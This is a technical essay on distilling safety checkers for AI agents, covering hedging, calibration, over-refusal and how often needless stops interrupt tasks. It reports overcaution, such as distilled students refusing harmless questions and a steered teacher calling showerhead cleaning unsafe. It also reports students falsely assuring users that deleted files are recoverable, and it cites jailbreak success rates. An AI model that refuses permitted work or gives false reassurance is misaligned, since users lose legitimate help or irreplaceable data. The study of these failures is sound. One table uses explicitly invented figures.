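An agent might free disk space by running a command that permanently deletes files, moving files to the trash, or running the company's own script, `cleanup.sh`. The teacher has learned what the command and the trash folder do, so it writes that the command "will permanently remove" the files, or that the user can restore them from the trash. It has never seen the script's contents, so it writes "this may be irreversible", where "may" reflects the missing information.

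The SFT loss rewards the student for using the same word as the teacher in the same state, regardless of what the student knows. The student can therefore learn to write "may" whenever it describes a script, even when the history shows that the script permanently deletes files. It can also learn to write "the user can restore the files" about commands it doesn't understand. This false assurance is worse than an unnecessary hedge because it removes a reason to check the command.

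The teacher's hedges about the history should transfer better than its hedges about how a command works, because the student can also read the history. A developer can separate the two kinds by having the teacher give a reason for each hedge, as in "the history does not show what `cleanup.sh` deletes".

Some evidence suggests that students copy how often a teacher expresses doubt. In the chemistry experiment described earlier, the rate at which the student used phrases such as "wait" fell almost to the teacher's. Those phrases mark second thoughts about a calculation, so they are only a rough guide to hedges about consequences. Sun and colleagues measured Tri-Guard's decisions and how those decisions affected agents, but not how often Tri-Guard hedges.

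A developer could test whether hedges carry any information by running each proposed command on a disposable copy of the server and recording whether anyone could undo the result. Counting hedges would not show this. The invented figures below give the share of actions that were irreversible, grouped by what each model had written.

| Wording in the analysis | Teacher | Student |
|---|---:|---:|
| "will permanently remove" | 97% | 71% |
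| "may be irreversible" | 52% | 48% |
| No warning about permanence | 2% | 24% |

A user who relied on the absence of a warning would be wrong 2 percent of the time with the teacher and 24 percent with the student, even though the two models could use each wording equally often and produce analyses that look alike.

A hedge is also more useful if the agent then checks the doubtful point. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to estimate how far to trust an agent, includes a detector that scores a model's reasoning by its ratio of hedging to verification. A student that hedges throughout its reasoning but checks nothing would have a high ratio.

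### Whether confidence matches accuracy

A model's certainty also shows in how much its answers vary across repeated samples. For *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) trained ten DistilGPT2 students on a GPT-2 teacher's answers to biomedical questions, with one sampled answer per question. Each student's answers varied noticeably less than the teacher's. Cui and Pei attribute this to the student seeing only one of the many answers the teacher could have given to each question, and learning to favour it.

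Separately trained students still differed from one another. When the researchers made small random changes to the students' starting parameters but kept the training text the same, the students differed more from the teacher and from each other. Getting the same answer repeatedly from one student is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right. One checker might approve the backup deletion ten times out of ten, while another trained on the same analyses rejects it every time.

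These models were very small by current standards, and the researchers measured how similar the answers were in meaning, not whether the students' confidence was justified. The narrowing also doesn't always happen. When 20 students started with the same parameters and trained on the same teacher answers, their own answers varied more than the teacher's, though only negligibly.

Training on five teacher answers per question instead of one brought the students' pattern of variation closer to the teacher's, raising $R^2$, a measure of correlation, from 0.071 to 0.138. Also weighting teacher and student answers by how much each varied raised it to 0.152. The students' answers moved closer to the correct ones too, but the variance between students did not fall (0.015 before, 0.017 after).

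Filtering risk analyses by decision match can make the student overconfident even if the teacher is not. Suppose 100 doubtful states look the same to both models, and the right decision is "update" in 70 and "proceed" in 30. A teacher that can't tell them apart might write "update" 70 percent of the time, which is calibrated. The filter keeps 49 correct "update" analyses and 9 correct "proceed" analyses. A student trained on these learns to choose "update" 84 percent of the time, although "update" is right in only 70 percent of the states. Sampling up to eight analyses per state and keeping one that passes would lower the student's rate to about 71 percent, but the extra "proceed" analyses would be lucky guesses.

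#### Copying a calibrated teacher

A student that perfectly copies its teacher's stated confidence can still be badly calibrated. If a teacher states 90 percent confidence in 100 decisions and gets 90 right, it is calibrated. A student that states the same confidence but gets only 70 right is overconfident by 20 points. Similarly, according to *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), distillation that matches the teacher's full probabilities transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration.

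Lin and colleagues call this loss of calibration between teacher and student the calibration-transfer gap, and write that transfer to smaller agents is "largely untested". A developer could measure it by grouping each model's decisions by stated confidence. With $n_b$ decisions in group $b$ and $N$ in total, the expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

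The gap is then the student's error minus the teacher's, or 20 points in this example. This test would not work on SafePred's published risk scores, because every flagged action had the same score.

The teacher may be overconfident too. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher answering multiple-choice mathematics questions had an average confidence of 74.5 percent but was right only 44.7 percent of the time. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the answer from the teacher's internal activations, and it was 52 percent confident and 50.3 percent accurate. A student trained on the probe's probabilities was 35.5 percent confident and 29.4 percent accurate, so its confidence was low, like its accuracy. Similar averages do not prove that a model is less confident in the answers it is more likely to get wrong. The method also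 requires access to the teacher's activations, which companies do not offer for closed frontier models.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) argues that on-policy distillation makes students overconfident when the teacher has information, such as the correct answer, that the student will lack when it works alone. The teacher expresses high confidence because it has the answer, and the student learns to express the same confidence without it. The paper proposes training confidence separately from the rest. The student attempts each problem several times without the extra information, and its success rate becomes the target for its stated confidence. If it reached the right decision about the backups in six of eight attempts, it would learn to state 75 percent confidence. Developers who use a decision-match filter already have the labels this requires.

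Adjusting the confidence after training takes less compute, but it cannot supply knowledge the student lacks. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* notes that methods with a statistical guarantee give valid but uninformative sets of answers when applied to a weak student. For a checker, such a set might be "proceed, update or refuse", which is certain to contain the right decision but doesn't narrow the choice.

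Confidence is harder to assess in agents than in models that answer single questions. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in a task. The study did not include distilled students, but its findings are a reason to test a student's confidence separately at early and late steps.

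### More refusals in the wrong places

Distillation can make a model refuse more often without making it more careful. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared chat models before and after training meant to improve their reasoning. In one test, the models judged whether a person in a short everyday scenario had done something wrong, a task they had no reason to refuse. In another, they were asked about events after their training data ended, so they should have declined to answer.

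| Training | Ethics questions refused | Ethics questions answered correctly | Questions about later events refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original models) | 0.5% | 59.1% | 24.5% |
| SFT on reasoning text | 82.7% | 25.7% | 77.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.8% | 53.3% | 16.7% |
| Distillation from a reasoning model | 32.0% | 52.5% | 8.2% |

The distilled models refused about 60 times as many harmless ethics questions as the original models, but a third as many questions whose answers they could not know. Reinforcement learning had a similar but milder effect. A single overall refusal rate would have hidden this because the two changes partly cancel out. The equivalent in an agent would be a student that refuses to clear a package cache but approves the backup deletion without knowing whether another copy exists.

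The SFT figures look more like a sign of general damage than of caution. The SFT models also refused 73.6 percent of questions about 2023, which they should have been able to answer, and got almost none right. The group names are also a little misleading, since developers usually distil reasoning models by SFT on a teacher's text. The difference may have more to do with the data and the amount of training than with the method. In the 1.5-billion-parameter models that Kini and colleagues examined, the KL divergence from the original model on the ethics questions was 410 after SFT and 27 after distillation. None of this training was designed to teach caution, so training on risk analyses could have a different effect.

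Tri-Guard's results are more encouraging on this point. Sun and colleagues report refusals on AgentHarm with Qwen3-32B as the agent, so Tri-Guard can be compared with its untrained base model. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives $d' = z(H) - z(F)$, where $H$ is the share of harmful tasks refused, $F$ is the share of harmless tasks refused, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that refusals separate harmful from harmless tasks better, regardless of the overall tendency to refuse.

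| Checker | Harmless tasks refused | Harmful tasks refused | $d'$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1.1% | 11.4% | 1.1 |
| Untrained, reasoning off | 36.9% | 97.7% | 2.3 |
| Untrained, reasoning on | 42.6% | 98.3% | 2.3 |
| Tri-Guard | 17.0% | 88.6% | 2.2 |

With reasoning turned on, the checker refused ten more of the 176 harmless tasks and one more of the 176 harmful ones. It became stricter but no better at telling the two apart. Distillation made it more lenient, removing 35 needless refusals and 16 justified ones. The difference between a $d'$ of 2.3 and 2.2 is too small to be meaningful.

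This measure leaves out Tri-Guard's main advantage, its use of "update", but it does suggest that on plainly harmful and harmless tasks, the student learned more about when to hold back than about how to recognise harm. Tri-Guard also still causes some over-refusal, raising refusals of harmless tasks from 0–4 percent to 12.5–19.3 percent across the four agents.

### What needless stops cost over a whole task

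A checker reviews every step, so even a low rate of false alarms adds up. If it needlessly stops a share $p$ of harmless steps, and the steps are independent, the chance that it interrupts a harmless task of $n$ steps at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Harmless steps stopped | 5-step task | 20-step task | 50-step task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 22% |

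A checker that correctly allows 95 percent of harmless steps would interrupt almost two-thirds of harmless 20-step tasks. To interrupt only one in ten, it would have to allow about 99.5 percent of harmless steps. Benchmarks with short tasks can therefore make a checker look better than it would be on long ones. For instance, if the harmless AgentHarm tasks took five steps each, Tri-Guard's 17 percent refusal rate would correspond to about 53 percent on 20-step tasks.

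Steps in a real task are not independent. Lin and colleagues explain that each step depends on what the agent did and read before, and they found that errors were linked along real trajectories. False alarms probably cluster in the same way, since a checker that flags a folder's name may do so every time the agent uses that folder. In the extreme case, a checker that stops 5 percent of steps could stop every step in 5 percent of tasks and none in the rest. The 64 percent figure is a reasonable warning, but a developer has to measure the real rate on complete tasks.

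The damage also depends on the type of stop. A needless "update" usually delays the agent briefly while it revises its plan, but a needless "refuse" from Tri-Guard ends the task and wastes the work already done. If four-fifths of the stops in the 5 percent example were updates that the agent resolved, the checker would refuse 1 percent of steps and end 18 percent of 20-step tasks.

If each stop instead asks the user for permission, the user may give up reading the warnings. Suppose that one step in 200 is dangerous, and the checker stops 90 percent of dangerous steps and 5 percent of harmless ones. Only about one stop in 12 would then be for a dangerous step. After approving eleven harmless commands, a user could easily approve a twelfth that deletes the backups. If the checker stopped only 2 percent of harmless steps, about one stop in five would be for a dangerous step.

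### Keeping a student from refusing too much

A student does not have to inherit its teacher's over-refusal. The clearest example is in *SafeSteer*, where Li, An and colleagues (2026) built a teacher that refuses almost everything by adding a "refusal direction" to a model's internal activations. They found this direction by comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. When a user asked for an easy way to clean a showerhead, one such teacher replied that cleaning it was not safe. The student began as an ordinary copy of the same model.

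The researchers then used on-policy distillation to train the student on only 100 prompts, all harmful, with a loss that covered only 50 tokens linked to refusal, such as "illegal" and "unethical". The table shows how often each model refused across 805 harmless requests, based on a search for phrases such as "I cannot".

| Model | Before training | Student | Teacher |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.2% | 4.0% | 96.3% |
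| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.4% | 2.7% | 94.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.1% | 2.2% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.6% | 1.2% | 99.9% |

The students became safer, but by very different amounts. Averaged over seven tests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 4.6 to 1.5 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 3.8 to 3.5 percent for Llama-3-8B. Refusals of harmless requests nearly doubled in the two Qwen students, but from a very low rate. The phrase search used to detect refusals also counts some useful answers, such as one that calls a method "not recommended".

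This is most likely because the training never included the teacher's behaviour on harmless requests. But in the chat-safety study described earlier, leaving out the harmless examples sharply raised over-refusal. That study used SFT on all the teacher's tokens, so SafeSteer's narrow loss and small amount of training may matter as much as its choice of prompts. Li and colleagues found that training on all tokens reduced mathematics and coding scores, but they did not report how it affected refusals of harmless requests.

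The results were sensitive to the choice of tokens. When the researchers selected them from an ordinary model's responses instead of the refusing teacher's, the list for Llama-3-8B consisted mostly of line breaks. The student learned to insert empty paragraphs, and the attack success rate on one benchmark rose from 1 to 75 percent.

The result is promising for agents but incomplete. The teacher was no more capable than the student and taught it only to refuse. The harmless requests were ordinary questions, whereas a checker's difficult cases are harmless actions that look dangerous, such as deleting a folder that has a tested off-site copy. A developer would need to test the checker on those cases even if the training leaves them out.

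#### Reasoning only where it is needed

Another remedy is to have the student skip the safety analysis when a request doesn't need it. *EASE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on chat models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The researchers first used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model to teach each student to reason about safety on 10,000 harmful prompts. The student then applied this reasoning to nearly every request, including harmless questions.

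To narrow it down, the researchers looked for jailbreaks that the original student failed to refuse before it learned to reason about safety. They trained the reasoning student on 1,500 of these with written reasoning, plus 1,000 plainly harmful requests and 1,750 ordinary ones with direct answers. The student learned to reason about attacks that had worked on the original model and to respond directly to everything else.

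On three tests of general knowledge, common sense and mathematics, the students never used safety reasoning. They used it on 0.6 to 4.5 percent of plainly harmful requests and on about 80 percent of the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak. On the common-sense test, their answers were about 90 percent shorter than those of students that reasoned about every request. They were no less safe overall. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 6.9 percent of the time against the smallest student, compared with 11.7 percent against a student that always reasoned, although the choice of teacher may account for part of that difference.

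Shi and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary tasks but did not measure refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Their results therefore show that a small model can learn when to reason about safety, but they do not show that this prevents needless refusals.

The approach could still reduce the needless interruptions calculated above. If only 4 of an agent's 20 steps needed an analysis and the checker needlessly stopped 5 percent of those, it would interrupt 19 percent of harmless tasks instead of 64 percent. Choosing those four steps is hard because an agent's dangerous command may look like routine maintenance, whereas a jailbreak often has a recognisable form, such as an elaborate role-play. The developer could require an analysis before every deletion, payment or outgoing message, regardless of the student's own assessment. For other actions, the developer could follow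 EASE by running the student on labelled states without an analysis, then training it to write one for the kinds of steps it gets wrong.
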